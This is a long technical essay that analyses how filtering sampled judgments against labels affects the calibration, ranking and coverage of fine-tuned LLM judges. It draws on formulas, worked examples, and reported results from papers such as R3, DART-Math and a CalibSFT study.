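According to the formula, filtering could raise a judge's measured accuracy without teaching it anything about which answers are better. Suppose a judge votes for the answer it favors with probability 0.70 on half the cases in a test set and 0.90 on the other half. If the judge is calibrated and gives one random verdict per case, it is right 70% of the time, because it sometimes votes against the answer it favors. After training on all matches, it votes for that answer more often, and a single verdict is right 76% of the time.

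The judge's majority verdict over many samples is right 80% of the time both before and after training. When confidence is measured as the share of votes for that verdict, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.12 and the Brier score worsens from 0.150 to 0.164. The AUROC stays at 0.66.

If the assumptions hold, a higher *q* always gives higher learned odds under all four filters, so filtering doesn't change the order of cases or the AUROC. Filtering does inflate the judge's confidence, but because the order is preserved, relabelling the confidence scores after training can in principle correct the inflation.

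In practice, the order of cases may be hard to read, because keeping all matches moves cases at 0.90 and 0.91 to within 0.0025 of each other, and small errors in the estimated probabilities can then swap them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analyse this problem for undersampling and find that undersampling improves the ranking of two cases only where it spreads their probabilities apart enough to outweigh the extra noise from a smaller dataset. By that standard, keeping all matches could help to rank close calls, since it pushes probabilities near 0.5 apart, but it should make clear cases harder to rank.

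Someone who estimates confidence from a few samples would notice the effect sooner. On a case where the judge chooses A with probability 0.90 before training, ten samples are all A 35% of the time. After training on all matches, this rises to 88%. Most of the clearer cases then have the same measured confidence of 1, and ranking them requires many more samples.

### Repeated rounds

Some recipes repeat the loop with the trained judge as the sampler. The true odds stay the same, but the distortion now depends on the new judge's votes, which are already too one-sided. If the filter keeps all matches, the judge's log-odds are three times the true value after the second round and *k* + 1 times the true value after *k* rounds. The table shows cases that start at 0.70 and 0.90, again with four samples per case.

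| What training keeps | 0.70 after one round | After two | In the limit | 0.90 after one round | After two | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matches | 0.845 | 0.927 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1 |
| All matches, except on too-easy cases | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| One match per case | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 1 |
| One match per case, mixed cases only | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

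The too-easy filter looks much more valuable over multiple rounds than in a single one. Because the distortion factor has a ceiling, confidence settles below 1 no matter how many rounds follow.

If training keeps one matching judgment per case, the judge's confidence settles short of certainty when the true odds of A are below the number of samples. When the odds are above that number, confidence climbs toward certainty, because the judge stops producing the rare judgments for B that would keep its confidence down. The threshold is a true probability of 0.80 for A with four samples and about 0.94 with 15.

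These limits agree with Davis and Recht (2025), *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, which shows that several popular algorithms increase some function *h* of the probability *t* of a correct answer. Rewarding every correct sample equally, which corresponds to keeping all matches, gives *h(t)* = *t*. Averaging over the correct samples for each question, which corresponds to keeping one match per case, gives a function close to log *t*.

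The choice of *h* affects calibration. If 70% of the cases that look alike to the judge are labelled A, and the judge votes for A with probability *t*, its average score is 0.7*h(t)* + 0.3*h*(1 − *t*). With *h(t)* = *t*, the score is 0.3 + 0.4*t*, which is highest when the judge always votes for A. With *h(t)* = log *t*, the score is highest at *t* = 0.7, the true frequency. *SanSi* (2026) makes the argument about *h(t)* = *t* for a model that outputs probabilities over a set of options. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is largest when all the probability is on one option, so it trains the model to choose the right answer but not to give accurate probabilities.

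*RL2ML* (2026) describes the same difference as a weight on each case. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every case a weight of 1, while maximum likelihood, the objective with the logarithm, gives it 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of success. A case the model gets right one time in ten therefore counts ten times as much, so surprising labels continue to influence training.

With a finite number of samples, the correction is incomplete. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that averaging over the successes leaves a factor of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of at least one success, which is the same weight as in the table for one match per case. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning is only a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood, and uses additional samples to close the gap. Davis and Recht describe a version with no gap, in which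 the model keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers. For a judge, this would mean that every case contributes equally and the learned odds are the true odds, though a case the model almost never gets right would require a very large number of samples.

Many judges go through reinforcement learning after the filtered stage, and the choice of algorithm can add more overconfidence. GRPO, a popular method, divides each reward by the spread of rewards among samples for the same question. For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht find that its *h* is close to the arcsine of √*t*. On the 70% cases, this too gives the highest score at certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested models that predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, using a log-likelihood reward, which should favour honest probabilities. Models trained with GRPO were still highly overconfident, while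 those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated, a difference the paper attributes to GRPO's division by the spread. Those models were not judges, but the result suggests that calibration measured after both stages of training can't be attributed to the filter alone.

### A sampling model that is already miscalibrated

The formula assumes that the model writing the judgments is already calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that base language models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when it measured confidence by sampling repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning. However, its four datasets don't provide evidence about judging.

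But most recipes sample from models that have had further training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that such training significantly degrades calibration, including an analysis in which Zhu and colleagues (2023) identify instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes. The sampling model's votes are therefore likely to be too one-sided even before filtering.

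The formula extends to cases where the model votes for A with probability *q* but the label is A with probability π. The true odds become π/(1 − π), and the distortion factor stays the same. For example, if the model votes for A with probability 0.90 on cases where only 80% of the labels are A, the true odds are 4 to 1.

- All matches: the judge learns 0.973.
- All matches, except on too-easy cases: 0.907.
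- One match per case: 0.921.
- One match per case, mixed cases only: 0.800, which corrects the original overconfidence.

Training on unfiltered judgments would reproduce the model's own confidence of 0.90, and training once on every label would give 0.80. Labels can therefore improve calibration, and the question is how much of that improvement a filter cancels.

The problem is more serious when the model is biased towards the worse answer. Suppose one answer in each pair is much longer, and the model picks it 70% of the time although it is better in only 40% of pairs. After training on all the votes that match the labels, the judge would pick the longer answer 61% of the time, compared with 40% if it had been trained on the labels alone. This happens because the filter discards most of the examples in which the shorter answer is better. The ranking suffers too, since the learned confidence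 reflects the bias as well as the true frequency.

Sampling temperature has a similar effect. For a model that gives a verdict without a critique, a temperature of 0.7 raises a calibrated probability of 0.70 to 0.77. If the filter keeps all matches, the trained judge's confidence would be 0.89 instead of 0.845. Low temperatures should therefore make the match filter more harmful. For a model that writes a critique first, the size of the effect is harder to predict.

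### What the judge can see and fit

A second assumption is that the trained judge can distinguish cases with different values of *q* but has no other information that would reveal the label. Either part of this assumption can be false.

Many recipes use a large model to write the judgments and train a smaller model on them. Suppose the large model's vote is 0.90 on half of a set of cases and 0.50 on the other half, and the small judge can't distinguish the halves. The correct confidence for the small judge is then 0.70 on every case. The table compares what it would learn with the earlier result for a judge that sees only 0.70 cases.

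| What training keeps | Cases all at 0.70 | Half at 0.90, half at 0.50, indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| All matches | 0.845 | 0.803 |
| All matches, except on too-easy cases | 0.786 | 0.657 |
| One match per case | 0.753 | 0.731 |
| One match per case, mixed cases only | 0.700 | 0.613 |

If a small judge can't tell hard cases from clear ones, removing unanimous cases makes it underconfident. The filter discards mostly clear cases, so the judge learns probabilities too close to 50% for cases of this kind. The mixed-case filter is therefore harmless only if the judge can recognise the remaining cases as the harder ones. For DeepSeek-GRM, where a much larger model wrote the judgments, this calculation leaves even the direction of the error uncertain.

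A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by having enough capacity to memorise the label of each training case. Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently expressive model, trained all the way to the optimum, puts all its probability on correct answers whichever function *h* it maximises. All four filters would then produce a judge that is certain on the training cases. The formula is useful only for predicting how confidence carries over to new cases, and only if training stops before memorisation dominates.

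The samples may also not be independent. Separate draws from one model on one prompt are independent, but a recipe might reuse the same grading criteria for all of them or otherwise make them alike. In the extreme case where all four samples are copies, keeping one match per case has the same effect on confidence as keeping all matches, and a filter for mixed cases keeps nothing. The effect of keeping all matches doesn't change, because the average number of matches doesn't depend on whether the samples agree.

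The formula also assumes that the judge fits the proportions in the kept data exactly, but brief fine-tuning may stop before it does. A judge that moves halfway from 0.70 to 0.845 in log-odds ends at about 0.78.

When a model is too simple to fit the data, selection can reverse the direction of an estimated effect as well as shift the model's confidence. Fithian and Hastie give a made-up example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression that can't represent this interaction estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Oatmeal eaters without a family history have so little risk that they barely affect the first fit, but they strongly affect the second. Whether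 filtering preserves a judge's ranking therefore depends on how well the judge fits the data, though such reversals may be rare in judges because language models are far more flexible than a regression on two variables.

Fine-tuning can also change confidence for reasons unrelated to selection. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and found that average token probabilities rose from epoch to epoch on most outputs, whether or not quality improved. Scores based on agreement between samples tended toward relative underconfidence instead. The study did not filter judgments, so it does not test the formula. However, its results show that an experiment would need an unfiltered control group to isolate the filter's effect.

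### Noisy labels

The best argument for match filters is that labels may not be clean, as the last assumption requires. Suppose the sampling model gives A a probability of 0.90 and is calibrated against the truth, but annotators record the wrong label 10% of the time. The recorded label is then A in only 82% of cases, so a judge trained on every label would learn a confidence of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.90.

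A match filter tends to remove incorrect labels because they usually contradict the model's votes. With four samples and one match kept per case, the judge would learn a confidence of 0.930, which is closer to 0.90 than the unfiltered result. Keeping all matches overshoots to 0.976. The mixed-case filter gives 0.82 because it ignores which side the label is on and so doesn't remove incorrect labels.

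This benefit depends on the model being right when it disagrees with the annotators. In the example of longer answers, the same mechanism removes correct labels and keeps the bias. The benefit also depends on the removed labels being errors. If people really disagree about which of two chat answers is better, the minority labels are part of the frequency that a calibrated judge should reproduce.

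### Which reading of confidence the formula covers

The predictions apply to confidence measured by repeated sampling, because *q* is the share of repeated samples in which the judge's verdict is A. They also apply to the verdict-token probability of a judge that answers without a critique, because that probability equals the vote share.

The formula also gives the size of the smaller shift expected at the verdict token after a critique. In the earlier example, the case is at 0.70 and the token probability is 0.99 after a critique that argues for A. If the filter keeps all matches, it multiplies the odds after that critique by the true odds for the case, 7 to 3, which raises the token probability from 0.99 to 0.996. Nearly all of the distortion is in how often the judge writes a critique in favour of A. Measuring the verdict token's probability after a single critique could therefore miss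 most of the effect.

The formula does not cover confidence that a judge states in words. The nearest evidence comes from models trained to answer questions and state their confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these models were less well calibrated when they learned the confidence statements only from correct responses than when they learned them from all responses.

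## Which cases disappear from the training set

Filtering changes how often each label appears among similar cases, and it also removes some cases entirely. It removes those that the sampling model never gets right and, in some recipes, those that it always gets right. In one judge's training set, removing both kinds eliminated four cases in five. In most of the cases at risk of removal, the sampling model's answers nearly all agree. The cases at risk include the model's most confident mistakes.

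### Survival with four samples

If a case has pass rate *p*, four independent samples all miss the label with probability (1 − *p*)⁴ and all match it with probability *p*⁴. The table assumes correct labels. The last two columns give the average number of judgments left per case when a recipe keeps every match.

| Pass rate | Survives match filter | Survives too-easy filter | Survives both | Judgments left, match filter | Judgments left, both |
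|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 99.99% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 94% | 88% | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 34% | 34% | 3.60 | 0.98 |

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce recipe in which the judge writes four judgments per case. One correct judgment is kept at random, and a case with no correct judgment is dropped. At a pass rate of 0.1, about 66% of cases are dropped. The recipe splits 2.5 million examples into batches that don't overlap, and the judge trains on one batch before sampling from the next, so a case dropped early in training doesn't return once the judge has improved.

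With only two possible verdicts, a pass rate of 0.1 means the sampling model picks the wrong answer nine times in ten. Its confidence in that answer, measured by repeated sampling, is 0.9, the same as on a case it gets right nine times in ten. If the model is calibrated, then across 1,000 cases with a confidence of 0.9, it favours the right answer on 900 and the wrong answer on 100. The match filter keeps nearly all of the 900 but only 34 of the 100, so keeping one match per case turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.96.

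The filter removes more of this evidence when the model is overconfident. If the favoured answer is right in only 800 of the 1,000 cases, there are 200 confident mistakes, and the filter removes 131 of them. Training on those 131 cases could have lowered the judge's confidence.

Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gets the case right. At a pass rate of 0.1, the share of cases with no match falls from 66% with four samples to 35% with ten and 0.5% with fifty. At a pass rate of zero, it stays at 100%.

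When a judge has more than two verdicts, a low pass rate is weaker evidence of a confident mistake. A judge that guesses at random on a scale from 1 to 5 has a pass rate of 0.2, so 41% of its cases yield no match in four samples. On such a scale, the match filter removes both confident errors and cases where the model was unsure.

### Counts from real data

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for both filters. The R3 judges are a family of models that grade answers against a written rubric. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one judgment for each of 20,000 cases, and about 14,000 matched the label. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model later trained as a judge, then judged each of those 14,000 cases five times without writing out its reasoning. Anugraha and colleagues dropped every case it got right all five times, leaving about 4,000.

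The match filter removed 30% of the cases. DeepSeek-R1 had only one attempt at each case, so this is its rate of disagreement with the labels, and it includes both confident mistakes and cases where the model was closely split and happened to sample the wrong answer. The too-easy filter removed 71% of the rest. If all those cases were equally easy, the small model would have needed a pass rate of about 0.93 for the filter to remove that many. Realistically, the cases varied in difficulty, so its pass rate must have been close to 1 on many of them.

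Removing the easy cases didn't clearly improve accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 89.3 on RewardBench after light fine-tuning on the 4,000 remaining cases and 90.2 after similar fine-tuning on all 14,000, though the larger set may have helped just because it was larger.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second count, from training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to compare answers to questions about images. The filter keeps a pair only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. It kept 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round. Guessing at random in each order would pass 25% of pairs, so much of the early loss probably came from position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer is wrong in one of the two orders, so the filter drops all its cases, however easy.

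The most detailed figures on unanimity come from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, in which Qwen3-8B answered each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times. Each answer received a target confidence halfway between the question's pass rate and the answer's own result, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, which is possible only if all 50 answers to the question were wrong or all 50 were right. Any four of those 50 answers would also be all wrong or all right, so a recipe with four samples and both filters would have discarded roughly 61% or more of these questions.

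That percentage doesn't apply directly to judges. A model that fails a mathematics question 50 times may have given 50 different wrong answers, and repeated sampling would reveal its uncertainty, whereas a judge that fails 50 times on a pair has chosen the same wrong answer every time. Zero matches are therefore much stronger evidence of misplaced confidence for a pairwise judge than for a model that answers open questions.

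These three counts show how much evidence about easy cases and confident mistakes was missing from the judge's training, but they don't measure the trained judge's confidence. They also don't separate out the share of cases where the sampling model picked the wrong answer every time, which matters most for calibration. The 61% combines those cases with questions the model always solved, which have the opposite implications.

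### The tilt towards easy problems

A hard case that survives may still contribute few judgments to the training set. With four samples per case and only a match filter, a case with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes on average nine times as many judgments as a case with a pass rate of 0.1.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this tilt toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a popular training set of filtered solutions to problems from the MATH competition benchmark. The hardest of the benchmark's five human-assigned difficulty levels had the most problems, but MetaMathQA had no solution for 51.1% of those problems, and only 10.5% of its solutions were for problems at that level.

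Tong and colleagues kept hard problems in the training set by continuing to sample solutions to them. One version of their dataset aims for 40 correct solutions to every problem, and another aims for up to 192 for the hardest problems and fewer for the rest. This is feasible because a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model can solve 90% of MATH test problems at least once in somewhat over 100 attempts. Models trained on the new datasets did better than models trained with ordinary rejection sampling. Easy problems still mattered, and the researchers made sure that each one kept at least one sampled solution.

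Extra attempts are a riskier remedy for judges. At a pass rate of 0.1, ten attempts produce one matching verdict on average. This restores a hard case's label to the training set, but the verdict may match by luck and come with a poor critique.

Some developers save unsolved cases for reinforcement learning. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for India's engineering entrance exam, reports 31,470 questions with no correct solution in four attempts. The developers used these questions only in the reinforcement learning that followed supervised training.

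Reinforcement learning often filters questions by difficulty too. GRPO compares each sample's reward with its group's average, so the reward provides no training signal when a group's samples are all right or all wrong. Dynamic sampling, part of the DAPO training method, discards such groups and generates new ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* used about 600 batches of generated answers for 160 training steps with groups of eight, even after removing the questions that the base model always solved. If all the batches were the same size, about 73% of the groups were all right or all wrong.

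A judge trained with GRPO after rejection fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, can therefore fail to learn from a confident mistake in both stages. If every sample for a case is wrong in the first stage, the judge has no text to imitate. If the case's pass rate is still 0.1 in the second stage, a group of eight samples is all wrong 43% of the time, and such a group gives the judge nothing to learn from.

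Developers can also set the mix of cases directly. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a training set cut from 100,000 cases to 7,900 by sampling across topics, difficulty levels and winners rather than selecting by pass rate. Easy cases fell from 55.9% to 38.9% of the data, and hard cases rose from 6.1% to 16.8%.

### When missing inputs do harm

A change in the mix of cases doesn't always harm calibration. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies models that are trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another, while the relation between input and label stays the same. If the model can represent that relation exactly, ordinary training still recovers it, given enough data. Otherwise, training produces an approximation that fits the most common training inputs best. Weighting each training case by the ratio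 of its frequency in use to its frequency in training corrects this.

As Zadrozny (2004) stated the condition in *Learning and evaluating classifiers under sample selection bias*, the chance of keeping a case may depend on the input, but among cases with the same input it must not depend on the label. A filter that removes every unanimous case meets this condition, but a match filter alone violates it.

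Even a filter that meets the condition can miscalibrate a judge that is too weak to tell clear cases from close ones. In the earlier example, a large model judged equal numbers of cases at 0.90 and 0.50, and the small judge learned 0.61 instead of 0.70. If there are 500 cases of each kind, 172 clear ones and 438 close ones survive the filter. Weighting each surviving case by one over its chance of survival, about 2.9 for clear cases and 1.1 for close ones, restores the original balance and the correct 0.70.

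This repair works only if every kind of case has some chance of surviving. If the large model is right every time on the clear cases, they all drop out. The correct confidence for the small judge would then be 0.75, but the judge would learn 0.50 from the close cases, and reweighting those cases could not change that.

Reweighting is also unreliable for cases that rarely survive the filter. At a pass rate of 0.999, about one case in 250 has both passes and failures among four samples, so each survivor would need a weight of 250 and the result would depend on a few examples. Shimodaira found that less extreme weights can work better in small samples because they make the estimate steadier, though they add some bias.

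Reweighting the selected cases can't restore a verdict that none of them has. The original data in *FairJudge* included the label "both bad" for pairs in which neither answer was acceptable, but none of the 7,900 selected cases had it, so a judge trained on them has no example of that verdict.

Unlike a statistician with an incomplete sample, developers of judges still have the dropped cases and their labels, and lack only critiques that reach the labeled verdicts. They can use hinted sampling to get those critiques, or train on the verdicts alone. Xu and colleagues train on some verdicts without critiques, but they make these examples by deleting critiques from cases that passed rejection sampling, so the dropped cases are still missing.

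### Wrong labels and real disagreement

A wrong label makes an easy case look hard. Take 1,000 cases on which a model picks the truly better answer 90% of the time, and suppose that 50 of them have the wrong label. The pass rate is then 0.9 on the 950 correctly labelled cases and 0.1 on the other 50. With four samples:

| Filter | Correct labels left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
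| None | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Match filter | 950 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Match and too-easy filters | 327 | 17 | 5.0% |
| Too-easy filter alone | 327 | 50 | 13.3% |

The match filter removes most of the wrong labels. Adding the too-easy filter brings their share back to 5%, because it removes two thirds of the correctly labelled cases and almost none of the mislabelled ones. A recipe that dropped the easy cases and then used hints to get a matching judgment for every remaining case would come close to the last row. The 17 mislabelled cases that survive the match filter are especially misleading because each comes with a critique that argues for the worse answer.

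The filters in *R3* would have a similar effect, although they use two different models. If each model independently picked the better answer 90% of the time, the match filter would reduce the share of wrong labels from 5% to 0.6%, and the too-easy filter would then raise it to 1.4%.

For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues compared training pairs that used the known correct answer as the label with pairs that used the model's own most common answer in 16 attempts. The most common answer is sometimes wrong, but training on it led to scores that were on average 8.6% and 9.5% higher on two sets of benchmark cases. Part of the advantage came from having more training data, because more of these pairs passed the match filter. When the two training sets were the same size, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

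Using the model's own majority answer as the label may be good for accuracy but risky for calibration. When the model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, a match filter with correct labels will often drop the case. With majority labels, the case is more likely to stay in the training set, and the judge learns to prefer the wrong answer.

In other cases, people disagree about which answer is better. *PADMÉ* (2026) describes a method for building pairs that test evaluators of AI agents. Three annotators compared 150 pairs and rated their own certainty from 0 for a guess to 2 for certain. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. Two language models then filtered the pairs and tended to discard those on which the annotators had split.

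The annotators were not significantly more certain about the pairs that the filters kept. *PADMÉ* takes this to mean that the filters remove disagreement without removing difficulty. The evidence is weak, because one filter removed only 36 pairs and the other only 10, which is too few to detect a difference in certainty below about 0.2 points.

If filters for training data behave the same way, the data look cleaner, but the judge has fewer examples from which to learn moderate confidence, such as 67% when people split two to one on a pair.

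### Unseen questions and newer answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges handle questions and answers missing from their training. The questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. Each pair to be judged contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

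The judges were trained on filtered judgments from GPT-4o, which judged each pair several times. The filter removed pairs that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. Some judges learned by imitating the right judgments, some by DPO on right and wrong ones, and some by both.

The questions had already been filtered in a similar way, because a question yielded a pair only if the model answered it both correctly and incorrectly within 20 attempts. Depending on the model, between 36% and 65% of the DeepScaleR questions qualified, and between 34% and 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Weak models lost many hard questions and strong models lost many easy ones, which Singh and colleagues call a "medium-difficulty selection bias". These percentages describe the models that wrote the answers and do not measure how much the filter on GPT-4o's judgments removed.

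Singh and colleagues counted a judge as correct on a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders. On DeepScaleR, they compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on new answers to unseen questions. Accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and 0.6 points higher in the other. The judges trained only to imitate correct judgments usually had the smallest drops.

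Even when the questions stayed the same, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. The losses on MMLU-Pro were smaller. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

A question that a filter removes is unseen by the judge during training, so the first comparison roughly indicates how much removing it might hurt the judge's performance. The comparison can't show how much of the loss is due to filtering, because all the judges were trained on filtered judgments.

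Lower accuracy also makes a calibrated judge overconfident unless its confidence falls too. If its accuracy drops six points on newer answers and its average confidence stays the same, it is overconfident by six points. Singh and colleagues used greedy decoding, with one verdict for each order of a pair, so their results don't show whether the judges' confidence fell with their accuracy.

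## Controlled training experiments

Nobody seems to have trained the same judge with and without a match filter and compared the two versions' calibration. The best substitutes are three 2026 experiments in which researchers changed what a language model learned from its own answers, then measured its confidence. The models answered questions or rated their own answers, but none judged other models' answers, so any lesson for judges is an inference. The results suggest that leaving out wrong answers harms calibration somewhat, but that other choices in the same pipelines can harm it more.

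### Stated confidence learned from right answers

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes CalibSFT, a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning that teaches a model to state calibrated confidence. The training data come from 50 answers that Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, gave to each mathematics question. Before this training, Qwen3-8B stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of its answers, although many of its answers were wrong.

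CalibSFT keeps the reasoning in each answer but replaces the stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's pass rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for its right answers and 0.35 for its wrong ones. The average target over all its answers is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, which equals the pass rate. The targets are therefore calibrated for each question and still separate right answers from wrong ones.

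A match filter would break this by keeping only the right answers. The average target on the same question would then be 0.85, and on a question with a pass rate of 0.1 it would be 0.55. Every right answer has a target above 0.5 and every wrong answer has one below it, so a model trained only on right answers would get no targets below 0.5.

CalibSFT avoids the problem by training the model's reasoning only on right answers but its confidence on all answers. For wrong answers, the training loss includes only the confidence tokens, not the reasoning or the final answer. The model therefore learns to state a confidence such as 0.35 after a certain kind of mistake without learning to make the mistake. Because 61% of the raw confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT also balances the data by drawing 349 answers for each of 100 target values.

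An ablation compared this rule with two simpler ones. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Training | Reasoning learned from | Confidence learned from | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.32 | 34.36 | 33.20 | 71.90 |
| Correct-only | Right answers | Right answers | 59.89 | 16.98 | 18.95 | 77.58 |
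| Full supervision | All answers | All answers | 58.46 | 16.87 | 19.04 | 76.67 |
| CalibSFT | Right answers | All answers | 58.51 | 14.23 | 17.30 | 79.93 |

Training confidence on wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered the calibration error by 2.75 points and the Brier score by 1.65, and raised AUROC by 2.35. These changes are in the expected direction but small. Correct-only training already achieved 86% of CalibSFT's improvement in calibration error over the original model. The weighting of the loss mattered much more. When full supervision weighted every token equally, the long reasoning outweighed the few confidence tokens, and the calibration error was 27.65 instead of 16.87.

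The ablation appears to have one run per row. The paper repeats only some of the later reinforcement learning runs, where AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.41 across three seeds. If supervised runs vary as little, the AUROC gap is real. Correct-only training also had fewer confidence examples, probably about half as many, since half of the balanced data are wrong answers.

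The full-supervision result casts doubt on the idea that filtering is the main cause of the miscalibration. That model learned from every answer in the training set, right and wrong, yet its calibration was almost the same as with correct-only training. Calibration improved only when the model learned different things from its right and wrong answers. Perhaps imitating the reasoning in wrong answers harms calibration about as much as training on their low confidence targets helps it. A fourth model that learned reasoning from all answers but confidence only from right ones could test this.

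Averages over benchmarks can also hide errors in opposite directions. On GSM8K, where the model answers almost 95% of problems correctly, CalibSFT raised the calibration error from 3.35 to 30.61. Overconfidence can account for at most 5.4 points of the 30.61, so the rest must be underconfidence. The likely cause is the balanced training set, whose average target is 0.50 even though the model solves most easy problems. On the much harder MinervaMath benchmark, CalibSFT lowered the calibration error from 47.65 to 17.42. Correct-only training, which has no targets below 0.51, might do better on GSM8K and worse on MinervaMath, and these differences would mostly cancel out in the average.

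### What the right answers still contain

The correct-only row probably understates how much a match filter harms a judge's calibration. CalibSFT builds the pass rate into the target even for right answers, so the model can learn from right answers alone that some questions are harder than others. An ordinary judge's training data don't include pass rates.

Another ablation varied the weight of the pass rate in the target, using a smaller set of 5,400 answers, half right and half wrong. When the weight went from equal with the result to zero, so that every target was 0 or 1, the Brier score rose from 17.74 to 32.49 and AUROC fell from 79.68 to 68.10. The Brier score worsened by nearly 15 points, about nine times as much as it did when the wrong answers were left out of confidence training.

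Using the pass rate alone as the target, the opposite extreme, was less harmful. Right and wrong answers to the same question then had the same target, and the model had a Brier score of 19.90 and an AUROC of 73.29.

A second test of training on right answers only used the same small dataset. Its confidence targets came from SaySelf, an earlier method that sets confidence by how many of ten answers resemble each other. The resulting model did worst of the five compared, with a Brier score of 39.38 and an AUROC of 57.69. It isn't clear that the filter caused this, because 22% of the targets were 0.1 or lower even though all the training answers were right, and the model trained for half as many steps as the others.

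All these figures concern stated confidence, so they leave open how far the votes of a judge become one-sided after filtering.

### Selective coverage after reinforcement learning

A model that states only a narrow range of confidences before reinforcement learning can still do so afterward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the training signal for a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model writes that value. If a model writes 0.3 in one answer out of 200, the reward for honestly stating 0.3 has little effect on the model.

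RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, can make a model rely heavily on a few confidence values. After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR alone, its three most common confidence values accounted for 68% of its answers on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21% when CalibSFT came first. Adding CalibSFT also lowered the calibration error from 14.46 to 8.59 and raised AUROC from 82.36 to 86.32.

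The difference is larger in selective coverage. This test uses half of the questions to find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate under a set limit, with a 95% statistical guarantee. It then uses the other half to count how many answers pass that threshold.

| Test | Error limit | RLCR alone | CalibSFT, then RLCR | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 31.4% | 62.6% | 82.0% |
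| Mathematics | 20% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| General reasoning | 20% | 0% | 20.3% | 54.5% |

CalibSFT doubled the share of questions that the model could answer on its own at the 10% limit, but made little difference at the looser limit. With another reinforcement learning method, DCPO, coverage at the 10% limit rose from 1.6% to 33.3%. The 33.3% figure had a standard deviation of 21 points across ten random splits of the questions, so a single coverage figure can be unreliable.

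These results test the targets, the balanced sampling and the rule for wrong answers together. They can't show how much each part contributed, because no reinforcement learning run started from the correct-only model. That run would be especially informative for judges. If the filtered stage leaves a model that almost never expresses low confidence, the argument about rare values implies that reinforcement learning will struggle to bring low-confidence answers back.

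CalibSFT on its own also generalised poorly in one respect. On general reasoning questions, it made the model's confidence less useful for finding mistakes, lowering AUROC from 65.71 to 61.20. Confidence did move closer to accuracy on average, with calibration error nearly halving from 46.94 to 25.49.

### Supervised training that kept both verdicts

A second experiment seems to contradict the idea that training on right answers causes overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. For the tasks with free-form answers, the training data included the model's own answers that matched the known answer. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%.

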